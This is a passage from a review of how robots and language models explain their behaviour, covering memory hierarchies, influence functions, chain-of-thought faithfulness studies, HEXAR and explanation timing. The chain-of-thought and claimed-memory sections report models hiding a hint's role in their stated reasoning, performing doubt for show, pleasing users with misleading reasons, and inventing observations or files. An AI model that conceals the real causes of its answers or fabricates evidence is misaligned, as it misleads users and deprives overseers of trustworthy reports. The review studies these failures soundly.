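A robot that runs for months records far more than anyone would want to hear, so the software has to find the events relevant to a question. *Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience* (Bärmann, DeChant and colleagues, 2024) organises the record as a tree. The bottom level holds camera images, recorded speech and the robot's state. The levels above describe the objects in each scene, then events, then goals. A language model groups the goals into broader summaries until a single entry covers the whole history.

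When someone asks a question, another language model starts with only the top entry and opens the branches that look relevant. If the summaries don't contain the answer, it can have an image model examine the original pictures.

Bärmann and colleagues tested this on simulated household histories, the longest of which covered nearly two months, and on recordings from ARMAR-7, a real humanoid robot. The robot's recordings contained 3.3 hours of activity over two months. A language model graded the answers about the simulated histories, and its grades matched human grades 88% of the time. People graded the 30 answers about the real robot.

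| History | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 5 episodes, camera only | 9% | 40% |
| Simulated, 100 episodes, camera only | 15% | 35% |
| Simulated, 5 episodes, objects and actions known | 48% | 74% |
| Simulated, 100 episodes, objects and actions known | 34% | 62% |
| Real robot | 43% | 70% |

The system did much better when it had a correct list of objects and actions than when it had to recognise them from video. Perception errors therefore limit explanations of experience as well as the beliefs. The tests used language models from 2024, and newer ones would probably score higher.

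Most errors came from failing to find the right entry. In a version of the system using a different language model, 20 of the 30 answers about the real robot were at least partly wrong, and 19 of those involved this failure. In one case, the question was about the last time the robot had grasped the milk, but the language model opened the record of a different occasion. A mistake like this is hard for a listener to catch, because if the robot cited the wrong occasion to explain its belief about where the milk was, it would still be describing a real event, though not the one that produced the belief.

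Seven of the 20 faulty answers involved problems with the tree itself, such as a summary that described the robot only as having "performed various actions". A summary this vague doesn't indicate what is stored under it, so the model is unlikely to open the entry and find the details.

#### What a robot can afford to forget

Even a well-organised tree grows without limit, so *Learning to Forget* (Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues, 2026) gives each entry an expiry time, such as 15 minutes for a raw observation or a day for the summary of a goal. When an entry expires, a language model estimates its relevance and either keeps it for longer or deletes it. If a user asks about something the robot has forgotten, the user can tell it to remember such things in future, and the software turns this feedback into a written rule.

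In tests on simulated tasks and 20.5 hours of recordings from ARMAR-7, the system used 45% less memory and 35% less computing power at question time. Bärmann and colleagues also report that it maintained its accuracy, but in the first round of questions, versions that forgot did roughly half as well as a version that built its tree in the same way and kept everything. The researchers had deliberately made this round hard by timing the simulated questions to come after the relevant details had probably expired. After receiving feedback, the full system improved its accuracy by 70% in a second round about similar events.

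This kind of forgetting could be a problem for the experience layer, because the robot learns to keep what users ask about but may also need observations that nobody has asked about yet. If the image of the closed dishwasher expires after 15 minutes and the belief remains, the robot can say that the door is closed but not how it knows. It could avoid this by keeping any observation that supports a current belief, which would require links like those in a truth maintenance system. The software does mark the period from which it has deleted details, so the robot can at least tell users that it has forgotten something.

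*Learning to Live* (2026) describes a memory with a different kind of link, from descriptions to pictures. A robot called A3 Ultra recorded 24 hours in and around an office building, and its software kept 1,296 video frames. Each description has a timestamp and references to the frames that support it, so a person can check the original images. One question about a jacket is set at 12:30, before the owner came back for it. The timestamps matter because a record of the owner collecting the jacket could not explain what the robot believed at 12:30.

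### What the cocoa taught the baking robot

A log is enough to explain why a robot believes that a tray contains cocoa now, but not why it believes that trays can hold ingredients in general. Sridharan and Meadows' baking robot traces the general belief to an earlier experience of pouring cocoa onto a tray.

Sridharan and Meadows also give an answer for a different context, in which the robot poured cocoa into a bowl standing on a tray, then observed cocoa on the tray but none in the bowl. This trial taught the robot about trays by accident, and it contained two surprises. In the method that Mota and Sridharan later used for Baxter, a missing result suggests that the robot may not know about some condition that prevents the action, and an unexpected result suggests that it may not know about one of the action's effects. The empty bowl would therefore prompt a search for what went wrong with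 the pouring, while the cocoa on the tray would suggest a new rule about trays.

Sridharan and Meadows do not show how the robot got from the cocoa to a rule about ingredients in general, but they illustrate the basic step with another rule. A person says that a robot is labelling a big textbook, and the learner observes that a particular book now has a label. It infers that labelling any book causes that book to have a label. Applied to the tray, the same step would replace each named object with a variable for its type:

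$$\text{pour}(\text{rob}_1,\text{cocoa}_1,\text{tray}_1)\ \text{causes}\ \text{contains}(\text{tray}_1,\text{cocoa}_1)$$

$$\text{pour}(R,I,T)\ \text{causes}\ \text{contains}(T,I)$$

In the second line, $R$ is any robot, $I$ any ingredient and $T$ any tray. One trial with cocoa is weak support for such a broad rule, so the robot needs more examples. Mota and Sridharan's method collects and tests them as follows:

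1. The robot simulates the surprising action in different starting situations. It records the relevant facts and whether the surprise occurred, with variables in place of named objects.
2. It builds a decision tree, which starts from the action and branches according to those facts.
3. It turns a branch into a candidate rule if the examples on that branch mostly agree and there are enough of them.
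4. It tests the candidates on new examples and keeps those that reappear over several rounds of learning. A rule that the robot neither uses nor relearns gradually loses strength, and the robot eventually deletes it.

A robot that learned about trays this way could still answer by describing the cocoa it poured. Pouring the cocoa started the learning, but the rule would rest on many examples, most simulated. A listener who heard only about the cocoa would not know whether the robot had tried flour or whether pouring had ever failed. The baking robot is more informative about chopping, because it says that chopping sometimes fails if the ingredient is not butter. To support a general belief, an answer should probably include how many trials the robot ran, how many were real and what the exceptions were, with one trial as an illustration.

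### Tracing a prediction to training data

A neural network has no rule to trace back. Its training examples have all adjusted the same set of weights, so the question becomes how much each example contributed to a particular output. One could remove an example, retrain the network and see what changes, but repeating this for every example would usually take too long. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang popularised a shortcut for modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). An influence function estimates how the error on a new case would change if one training example counted slightly more:

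$$\mathcal{I}(z,z_{\text{test}})=-\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}\,H_{\hat\theta}^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

- $z$ is the training example, $z_{\text{test}}$ is the new case, and $\hat\theta$ is the set of weights after training.
- $L$ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is on one case.
- $\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$ is the gradient of the loss on the training example. It shows how that loss would change if the weights moved. The other gradient does the same for the new case.
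- $H_{\hat\theta}$ is the Hessian, which describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the final weights. Its inverse converts the pull of one example into an estimated movement of the weights.

A negative value means that giving the example more weight would reduce the loss on the new case. With $n$ training examples, removing $z$ changes that loss by about $-\mathcal{I}/n$.

Suppose a delivery robot predicts the length of a trip by averaging ten earlier trips. The average is 5 minutes, and the next trip takes 6. The model's only weight is this average. If the loss is half the squared error, the Hessian is 1 and each gradient is the prediction minus the actual time. The gradient for the new trip is therefore $5-6=-1$. For an earlier trip of 9 minutes, it is $5-9=-4$, so the influence is $-(-1)(1)(-4)=-4$. The table compares the formula's estimates with what happens when the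 robot leaves out a trip and recalculates the average.

| Earlier trip | Influence | Estimated change in loss if removed | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | −4 | +0.40 | +0.54 |
| 5 minutes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 minutes | +3 | −0.30 | −0.28 |

The 9-minute trip helped by pulling the average up towards 6, and the 2-minute trip hurt. The estimates are close to the real changes, but they are less dependable for large neural networks, where the Hessian is too big to compute exactly and training often stops before the weights settle at a minimum.

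The 5-minute trip had no influence on the prediction, even though it is the most similar of the three to the new one. An explanation based only on similarity would have chosen it. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) reviews robot explanations using Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's "ladder of causation", which distinguishes knowing that things occur together from knowing what happens when you change one of them. Finding a similar past case provides only the first kind of knowledge. To show that the case influenced the prediction, we have to work out what the model would have predicted without it.

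Even removing an experience to test its influence can mislead when several experiences support the same belief. If a robot has two clear images of the closed dishwasher, deleting either one leaves the belief unchanged, so neither appears to matter. But if both were deleted, the robot would have no grounds for the belief.

### Agents trained by reward

Removing experiences in groups reduces this problem. *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (Shripad Deshmukh and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to reinforcement learning agents, which learn to choose actions that lead to more reward. The agents in the paper learn from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, which are sequences of situations, actions and rewards.

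The software summarises each trajectory as a list of numbers and groups similar trajectories into clusters. It then retrains the agent several times, leaving out a different cluster each time. To explain a decision, it looks for a retrained agent that would have acted differently. If there are several, it chooses the one whose training data is most similar to the original set. It then attributes the decision to the cluster left out of that agent's training data.

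This tests removal directly, but it requires training many agents. The result is a group of trajectories, so somebody still has to work out what they have in common. Deshmukh and colleagues also compared their attributions with people's understanding of a simple navigation task. Agreement would suggest that the attributions make sense to people, but it wouldn't show that seeing them helps anyone predict the agent.

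Amal Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested prediction more directly in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They point out that an agent trained by reward learns how good each action is but discards the reasons. It may avoid a staircase, for instance, without retaining anything that identifies the stairs as the cause. Their software therefore trains additional models, called influence predictors, alongside the agent. Each one learns how strongly one source of reward or penalty affects the agent in different places. When a person asks why the agent did not take another route, the software compares the two routes and can explain that the other would have brought the agent closer to the stairs.

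In the user study, people who received these explanations were better at guessing what the agent would do than people who received other standard types. They also found the explanations more understandable, satisfying and useful. The explanations summarise what the agent learned about the stairs in training but do not mention any particular past event, so a person who doubted that lesson would need some other way to find the falls it came from.

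### Matching a language model's words to its training text

Robots increasingly use language models to plan and to answer questions, and much of what these models treat as true comes from text written by people with no connection to the robot. *OLMoTrace* (2025), by Jiacheng Liu and colleagues, describes a tool for tracing a model's answers back to such text. The tool works with OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish the training data. It searches trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) for passages that match parts of the model's answer word for word. It favours long and unusual matches and, within seconds, shows the user the documents that contain them.

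Suppose a household robot says that cast-iron pans should never go in the dishwasher, and the tool finds the same sentence on a cooking website. The match proves that the sentence was in the training data, and if the sentence is long and distinctive, the model may well have memorised it. But the match doesn't prove that the advice is right, or that the model would have answered differently without that page, since thousands of other pages give the same advice in other words. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it.

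Failing to find a matching sentence in the training data also proves little, because a model can learn a fact from one wording and express it in another. Or the robot may have got the sentence from somewhere else, such as an instruction its owner typed that morning. Checking a log of the language model's inputs would settle that faster than searching its training data.

### Whether recent history helps people fix a failure

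Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested what non-experts need to know when a robot gets stuck. A simulated Fetch robot had to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. It failed for one of six reasons, for example because the object was out of reach or hidden behind something. Each participant received one of five kinds of explanation. For a hidden object, they were:

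- no explanation,
- the failed action (the robot could not find the object),
- the failed action and its context (it could not find the object because the object was hidden),
- the failed action and recent history (it had finished scanning the objects in front of it but could not find the right one),
- or all three kinds of information.

The context is a belief about the current scene. The history belongs to the experience layer, although it covers only the last successful action.

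Das and colleagues recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded ten who made no mistakes before seeing any explanations, assuming they were not novices. The other 70 watched the robot succeed three times. They then tried to identify the cause and the solution for six failures without help, and for twelve more with their assigned type of explanation. The researchers measured how much scores improved between the two sets. Everyone saw their score after each failure, so even people without explanations could learn.

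The table shows the comparisons when Das and colleagues grouped the explanations by whether they included context or history.

| Comparison | Identifying the cause | Identifying the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Context against no explanation | Significantly better | Significantly better |
| Context against explanations without it | Significantly better | No significant difference reported |
| History against no explanation | Significantly better | Significantly better |
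| History against explanations without it | No significant difference reported | No significant difference reported |

Das and colleagues conclude that an explanation should include both context and history. The evidence for context is stronger. People who received history did better than people who received no explanation, but the benefit may have come from having any explanation at all. Showing that history itself helps would require a clear difference between explanations with it and without it.

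The test's design partly explains the result for context. An explanation that the object is hidden already gives the cause, so participants could identify it by reading carefully. Finding the solution required another step, and context helped less with that. The overall effect of context on solutions was not statistically significant, although the comparison with no explanation was.

Das and colleagues also separated external failures, which are visible in the scene, from internal ones in the robot's hardware or software. Compared with no explanation, explanations with both context and history helped people identify the causes of both kinds of failure, but helped them identify solutions significantly better only when the failure was internal. This makes sense, because a person can often see that something is out of reach but cannot see a fault in the controller.

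A second study tested whether the robot could produce these explanations itself. Das and colleagues trained a neural network on 60 kitchen simulations to turn the robot's state into a sentence with both context and history. Ten versions of the network averaged 82% accuracy on 12 simulations in an office. The networks sometimes confused an object that was too far away with one that was too close to its neighbours, which could mislead a helper.

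The researchers then gave people the best version's explanations, handwritten ones or none, and analysed the results from 41 participants. Both kinds helped people identify causes. For solutions, only the handwritten explanations were significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.038), while the generated ones narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.060). Das and colleagues found no significant difference between the two kinds and conclude that they were equally effective, but with 12 to 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference. They also chose the best version by its performance on the same office simulations that participants saw, which probably made the generated explanations look more reliable than they would be elsewhere.

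Neither study tested a longer history. A robot that had failed to grasp the same carton four mornings in a row could tell its owner, who might then check the gripper instead of moving the carton again.

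## Whether a stated explanation matches the real cause

The neural network that Das and colleagues trained to explain robot failures sometimes confused one cause with another, and a listener could not have detected the error from the explanation alone. A BDI agent is less likely to do this because it can take its explanation from the structures that produced the action. When the kitchen robot cites the closed door, its explanation is faithful because it would not have used its plan for opening the dishwasher if it had believed the door was open.

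Montese applies the same idea to a whole agent. She uses a scheme called the ladder of intentions, which runs from the designer's intentions at the top to the executed action at the bottom. Each level contains the causes of the level below, so a person can start with an action and ask why the agent chose it, then why it was following that plan, then why it put one desire ahead of another.

These answers can explain only what the readable structures represent. Love and colleagues built a robot that invites passers-by to interact with it. It estimates each person's pose, uses features such as distance and gaze direction to calculate how engaged they are, and then decides whether to approach them. The causal model covers only the last two steps, so the robot can explain that it approached someone because they were looking at it. But if the pose estimator mistook a coat stand for a person, the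 explanation would accurately describe the robot's belief without revealing the mistake. The same problem arises wherever rules use a learned component's output without checking it.

The gap between the stated explanation and the real cause is wider when a language model makes the decision or writes the explanation. Montese argues that because these models learn to predict the next word, the causal link between their input and output is less reliable, which makes it harder to explain their behaviour by its purpose. She leaves open whether a reliable explanation is always possible. Knowing how a model was trained can't settle this, so the evidence has to come from experiments that change something and compare the result with the model's own account.

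### Stated reasons

A language model can explain an action afterwards, or it can write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that explanations given afterwards are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection, and that a model may give a coherent but misleading reason, for example to please the user. Asking for an explanation can also change the behaviour being explained. The paper cites studies in which models performed worse when asked to explain themselves. A chain of thought seems more promising because it comes before the answer and can influence it, but it can still leave out something that affected the answer.

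*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether models' stated reasoning matched the real cause of their answers, using 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with a hint pointing to a randomly chosen wrong option. If the model switched to that option, Young counted the answer as influenced by the hint. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint's role.

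| What the hint claimed | Answers changed | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gave this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone had taken this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |
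| All hints | 10,276 | 69.7% |

In about three cases out of ten, the reasoning did not acknowledge the hint that had apparently changed the answer. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and larger models were not consistently better. A household robot could fail in the same way if it chose the red mug because its owner had just mentioned red, but said it chose that mug because it was the nearest.

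The exact percentages are uncertain. Overall acknowledgement was 82.6% when the same cases were judged by a second method, which searched for key phrases before consulting a panel of language models. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues found that the model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time, whereas Young found 74.8%. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Some answers may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint's claim. Young turned off random sampling but compared only one run with the hint and one without, and almost any added text can change an answer the model was unsure of.

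Young also searched for words related to the hints. These words appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests the models suppress the acknowledgement. But the prompt only required them to select an answer, without explaining it, so they may have had no reason to mention the hint again. Either way, a person who hears only a robot's final reply could miss information in its written reasoning.

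These tests can detect only causes a researcher has planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) instead looks for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, then "yes" again when the rivers are swapped, with a different argument each time. At least one argument is wrong, and something other than the stated reasoning may be behind both answers. The paper finds that models trained to reason at length are generally more faithful, but not entirely faithful.

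### Stated beliefs

A model's account of what it believes can also differ from the information it uses. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it processed a text. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent information. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers found the activation pattern that makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later, on average across 1,000 texts. They could then swap one word's pattern for another's without changing the rest of the activation.

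In one experiment, the model read a passage that was obviously in Spanish but never named the language. The researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" and gave the model several tasks:

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
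| Say whether the language changes partway through (it does) | Yes | Yes |

After the exchange, the model reported that the passage was French but continued it in Spanish. Across eight passages, its answers to the first two kinds of question reflected the exchange on nearly every trial, while the other two tasks were largely unaffected. The results were similar for eleven passages with fixed-width lines. In one, changing the model's internal character count moved its reported line length from 46 to 65, but it still broke its lines in the same place.

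The model can report only a small part of its internal state. When Gurnee and colleagues isolated the activation for a concept, such as a particular sport, the reportable part made up 6–7% of its variation. They also asked the model to think of an item in a category and name it, and swapped either the reportable part of the activation or the rest for that of another item. The new item entered the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials when they swapped the reportable part, and on 5% when they swapped the rest.

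Without interference, Sonnet 4.5 named the language correctly and also wrote in it, so the experiment doesn't mean that models usually misreport their beliefs. It shows that a report and an action can draw on different parts of the model, so a correct report doesn't guarantee that the action used the same information. The two are more likely to agree when the task requires several steps of reasoning. The model answered 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, but it answered 6 when the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant". Such replacements changed the answer as intended in 70% of 50 questions of this kind. If the same holds for robots, a robot's stated belief may be a better guide to why it chose a particular cupboard than to how it recognised the cup.

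A model's written reasoning can also suggest more doubt than the model has. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used small classifiers called probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations partway through its reasoning. It compared the probes with another language model that read only the text so far and judged whether it indicated an answer. On relatively easy questions, the probes predicted the final answer well before the text revealed it. For DeepSeek-R1, the rates at which the two methods gained accuracy during the reasoning differed by 0.417 on the easier questions but by only 0.012 on graduate-level science questions. For GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227.

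A probe's early prediction might reflect a first guess that the model would have abandoned if it had found a mistake. Boppana and colleagues found that when a model wrote that it was backtracking or had suddenly realised something, its internal confidence had usually shifted considerably during that response. Such remarks therefore seem to be some evidence of real uncertainty, even though much of the reasoning on easy questions may be for show.

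Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found in *Would this change your answer?* that reading a model's internal state directly, rather than relying on its own account, is not enough to find the cause of its behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript of another model's behaviour and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would alter it. None of the three tools they tested for reading activations improved its predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature to be changed and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. For one tool, the output explicitly named the feature as the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where changing it altered the behaviour.

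### Claimed memories

When a language model reports an observation or a past event, it may be describing something that never happened. Young's least acknowledged hint was a false statement that the models had already answered the same question in an earlier conversation. The models changed 650 answers to match the hint. They acknowledged the supposed conversation in 35.5% of those cases by the main measure and 68.6% by the second, so the rate is particularly uncertain. Both results suggest that a false memory can influence a decision without appearing in the explanation.

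In that experiment the researcher supplied the false memory, but Gurnee and colleagues describe a case in which the model supplied the false details itself. They told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. They then wrote the beginning of its reply, in which it claimed to have found one. The model's most likely next word was "elephant", although they had implanted nothing. The pattern for "elephant" had already been active while the model was reading the question. When the researchers did implant a concept, such as lightning, the model named it in most trials. A listener could not have told the real report from the invented one. Because the researchers forced the model to claim a detection, this case doesn't show how often it would make such a claim unprompted.

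Karvonen and colleagues found that a model invented a file name when one of its tools needed a file. Its instructions had told it to reply in a fixed form with no other text. When the researchers removed that rule, the model reported that the file was missing. A robot that has to fill in an "evidence" field in every explanation could invent an observation for the same reason, so the form should include an option for having no record.

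None of these experiments asked an agent to recount its own past and compared the answer with a log. That test would be fairly easy to run on a robot, which can store its observations outside the language model, with times and images. The robot's software could then reject any claimed observation that has no matching entry. This would catch invented events, but not a real event that the robot wrongly cites as the source of a belief. It also wouldn't help with lessons from training, because matching a statement to the training text doesn't show that the text caused the statement.

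### Computing an explanation and putting it into words

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the written reasoning of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that developers need ways to audit models besides reading their reasoning. One alternative for robots is to use a causal model to find the explanation and a language model only to put it into words.

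Suppose a robot is looking for someone to help it with a task, but the only person it detects is too far away. The person later asks why the robot didn't ask them for help. A counterfactual search, like the one for behaviour trees, produces a formal statement that the robot did not ask because the distance was 6 metres, and would have asked if it had been 3 metres. A language model then rewrites the statement as "I didn't ask you for help because you were too far away. I would have asked if you had been closer."

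The language model rewrites a statement from the causal model instead of working out the cause itself, so a mistake in its general knowledge is less likely to affect the answer. It can still leave out a condition or add a false detail, and any error in the causal model will carry over into the answer.

*HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) included this method in a larger explanation system for TIAGo, a home-assistance robot. The researchers set up 20 situations, such as a blocked path or a person who refuses to help, and ran three versions of each on the real robot. They asked three questions about each run, which gave 180 explanations per system. The comparison system was a single language model that received the same logs and settings. Three of the researchers marked the explanations without knowing which system had produced them.

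| | HEXAR | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Named the real cause | 97% | 73% |
| Included something false | 7% | 28% |
| Named the cause and included nothing false | 93% | 66% |

Love and colleagues cite HEXAR to support their claim that computing an explanation first keeps it more accurate than having a language model do everything. HEXAR only partly supports this claim, because its results compare whole systems rather than the effect of this step alone. It has a separate explanation program for each of five robot modules and selects one to answer each question. Only the program for the help-seeking module, which accounts for 8 of the 20 situations, combines a causal model with a language model. The programs for planning and navigation rely on language models that are given a selection of the robot's data.

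Accuracy also depends heavily on selecting the right program. When the researchers ran all five programs and had a language model combine the results, accuracy was only 67%. The combined explanations included the real cause 92% of the time but often added something false, mainly because the planning program, itself a language model, reported problems that did not exist.

The results for individual modules fit the claim better. The researchers report that the single language model was competitive in the other modules but had difficulty with help-seeking, where the causal model was better at finding the real cause. All the systems used the small language model phi4, so a stronger model might narrow the gap. A direct test would give two systems the same records of the same skill and have only one compute the cause before writing its explanation.

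### Whether an unfaithful explanation can still help

Someone who works with a robot may care more about what it will do next than about how it works internally. For that person, an explanation that doesn't match the real cause can still be useful if it helps them predict the robot's behaviour. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example of how to test whether an explanation helps with prediction. Suppose a model's explanation is that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. A user would then expect its answer about starfish to be that they swim too. If its answer is that they don't, the explanation has misled the user about the model, whether or not it sounded convincing.

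Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a large test of this kind. They asked 18 language models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and had the models explain their answers. Five other models then tried to predict each model's answer to a similar question, in which no more than two facts about the patient were different. They made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation achieved:

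$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{with}}$ and $A_{\text{without}}$ are the shares of correct predictions with and without the explanation, and NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If explanations raised accuracy from 80% to 85%, the NSG would be 25%, because the gain is a quarter of the possible improvement.

Across 7,000 pairs of questions, every model's explanations helped, with an NSG of 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. A model's own explanations helped more than those from another model that had given the same answer, even a stronger one. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about that particular model and not just good general reasons for the answer.

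All five predictors made a wrong prediction for between 5% and 15% of the explanations. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle implied that the pedestrians' sex made no difference, but the second answer shows that it did.

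The reply is therefore partly right, because these explanations do help predict how a model will answer a closely related question. But the predictors were language models, so Mayne and colleagues don't show that people would benefit equally. An explanation that helps predict behaviour also may not help someone fix a fault. If a programmer had made the kitchen robot always take the same route, its answer about the closed door would still predict its route as long as the door stayed closed, but leaving the door open would not change the route.

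To test whether a stated explanation matches the real cause, a researcher has to change the supposed cause. Karvonen and colleagues do so with behaviour that arises in ordinary use. In one case, the model Gemma 3 misdescribed a short piece of code that picks a random number. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses when the code's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". The repeated runs make chance a much less likely explanation for the difference.

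The researchers also trained models on the results of such experiments. The models became substantially better at answering yes-or-no questions about whether a particular change would alter their own behaviour, including on prompts from a different source. Training them to write open-ended explanations gave weaker and more mixed results. The researchers point out that anyone with access to the model could make the change and observe the result instead of asking for a prediction. An open-ended explanation would be more valuable because it could reveal a cause nobody had thought to test.

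## How an explainer chooses what to say, how much and when

A faithful explanation can still be useless to the person who hears it. It may come too late, answer a different question or repeat what the person already knows. A robot with a full record of its decisions, beliefs and experiences therefore has to select from it. The selection depends on the question, on what the robot knows about the person and on what is happening at the time. It has to settle a moment, a layer and a level of detail:

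1. The robot decides whether to explain an action before anyone asks.
2. If someone does ask, it works out which object, action and time they mean.
3. It chooses the layer, or the part of its software, that should supply the answer.
4. It leaves out what the person already knows or can work out.
5. It uses the person's reaction to correct its picture of what they know.

Suppose a guest walks into the kitchen as the robot opens the dishwasher. The owner, who ordered it to put the cups away, needs to be told the robot's belief about the closed door. The guest did not hear the order and probably needs to be told the goal first. The 2019 robot, which relied on cue words such as "briefly", could not distinguish the owner from the guest. Later systems do better at some of these steps, but each covers only part of the procedure.

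### When to explain

Wang and colleagues base the timing of explanations on surprise. For every action $a$, their robot keeps a set $\mathcal{N}(a)$ of the actions the user expects next. When the robot adopts a plan, it checks whether each action is in the set for the action before it. If not, the robot adds the action to that set and marks it for explanation, which it gives just before carrying out the action.

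If the sets start empty, the robot explains every step the first time. A developer can instead fill them in advance with actions that usually go together, such as opening a door and going through it. The robot could also keep separate sets for each user, so that it explains a kitchen trip to the guest but not to the owner who ordered it.

The kitchen survey supports the link between surprise and wanting an explanation. Participants rated how surprising they found each action from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. In 120 responses from 33 people, each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.93 to 5.62. That interval is probably too narrow, because the analysis appears to treat several answers from one person as independent. If the ratings went into the analysis as the numbers 1 to 5, the published figures imply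 that about 42% of people who were not at all surprised would want an explanation, rising to 89% at the middle of the scale. A robot that explained only surprising actions would therefore leave some people without an explanation they wanted.

The survey measured people's own surprise, whereas the robot has to infer it from pairs of actions. Its rule counts seeing something once as understanding it, even if the person was on the phone at the time. The robot updates the sets when it adopts a plan, so an action counts as expected even if the robot drops the plan before explaining it. The pairs also leave out the circumstances, so after explaining once that it went to the dishwasher because the door was closed, the robot would stay silent when it made the same trip for a different reason.

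Another gap in the published algorithm is that it compares only actions within the same plan, so it never checks a plan's first action. In the dishwasher case, the robot would not explain the surprising trip, because that trip is the first action of the plan for opening the door. In Wang and colleagues' prose description, the robot checks whatever action comes next, which would fix the problem.

### Which part of the robot should answer

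HEXAR, the explanation system for the TIAGo robot, chooses one of its five explanation programs for each question. Love and colleagues built a two-stage selector for this. A fixed rule first checks the robot's latest plan. If a skill failed, the rule selects the program for that skill, and if the plan was invalid, it selects the planning program. If neither applies, a language model reads the question and chooses the program.

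The selector chose correctly for 179 of 180 questions. By running one program instead of all five, HEXAR took an average of 1.7 seconds instead of 10.1. A single language model with all the data took 7.9 seconds.

The 99.4% measures how often the selector picked the program that the researchers had matched to the situation. In probably more than half of the 20 situations, a skill had failed or the plan was invalid, so the fixed rule selected a program without using the question. Every test question also concerned the problem or behaviour that the researchers had set up, which favours such a rule. If the robot recommended a pizza and then ran out of time while speaking, someone might still ask why it chose that pizza. The rule would select the speech program, which can explain only timeouts.

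The one error came from the language model. The planner had left out a trip to the living room to deliver a book, and the user asked, "Why didn't you go to the living room?" Perhaps because the question was about going somewhere, the language model selected the navigation program, which replied that it did not have enough information. The failure was fairly harmless, since the user at least knew that the question had not been answered.

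HEXAR's programs correspond to parts of the robot, so the score does not show whether it can choose between explaining a decision, a belief and an experience. The design would allow several programs for one module, with the selector choosing between them by type of user, so a developer could add one for each layer. The tested version has only one program per module. The selector also does not work out which alternative the person had in mind. Love and colleagues list turning everyday questions into formal contrastive ones as future work.

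### Finding out what the question refers to

A question can be unclear even when the robot knows which kind of answer to give. In *Answer me this*, Mota and Sridharan (2021) describe a simulated robot that moves a red cube and a yellow cube to the table so that it can put a yellow cylinder on a green cube. A person then asks, "Why did you put down the cube on the table?" The robot moved the two cubes at different times and for different reasons, so it asks which colour the person means. When the person says yellow, it explains that the yellow cube was on top of the green one, where the cylinder had to go.

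To choose its question, the robot compares the attributes that the person has not mentioned:

1. It prefers attributes that leave the fewest possible objects.
2. Among those, it prefers questions with the fewest attributes, since long questions are more likely to confuse people.
3. If several questions remain, it ranks the attributes by how much people like to use them and by a score for detecting them.

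In the paper's example, the weights are 0.6 for people's preference and 0.4 for detection. Colour scores $0.6\times0.5+0.4\times0.9=0.66$, ahead of size at 0.50 and shape at 0.36. Mota and Sridharan call the detection score "complexity" and describe it as the difficulty of detecting an attribute. But a higher score raises an attribute's rank, so it presumably measures ease of detection, since otherwise the robot would prefer to ask about the attributes hardest to detect.

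The robot can also use its rules to narrow down which object a person means. When asked to put a mug on "the yellow object", it rules out a rubber duck because its surface is irregular, and a cylinder because it has other things on top. It then asks whether the person means the yellow block.

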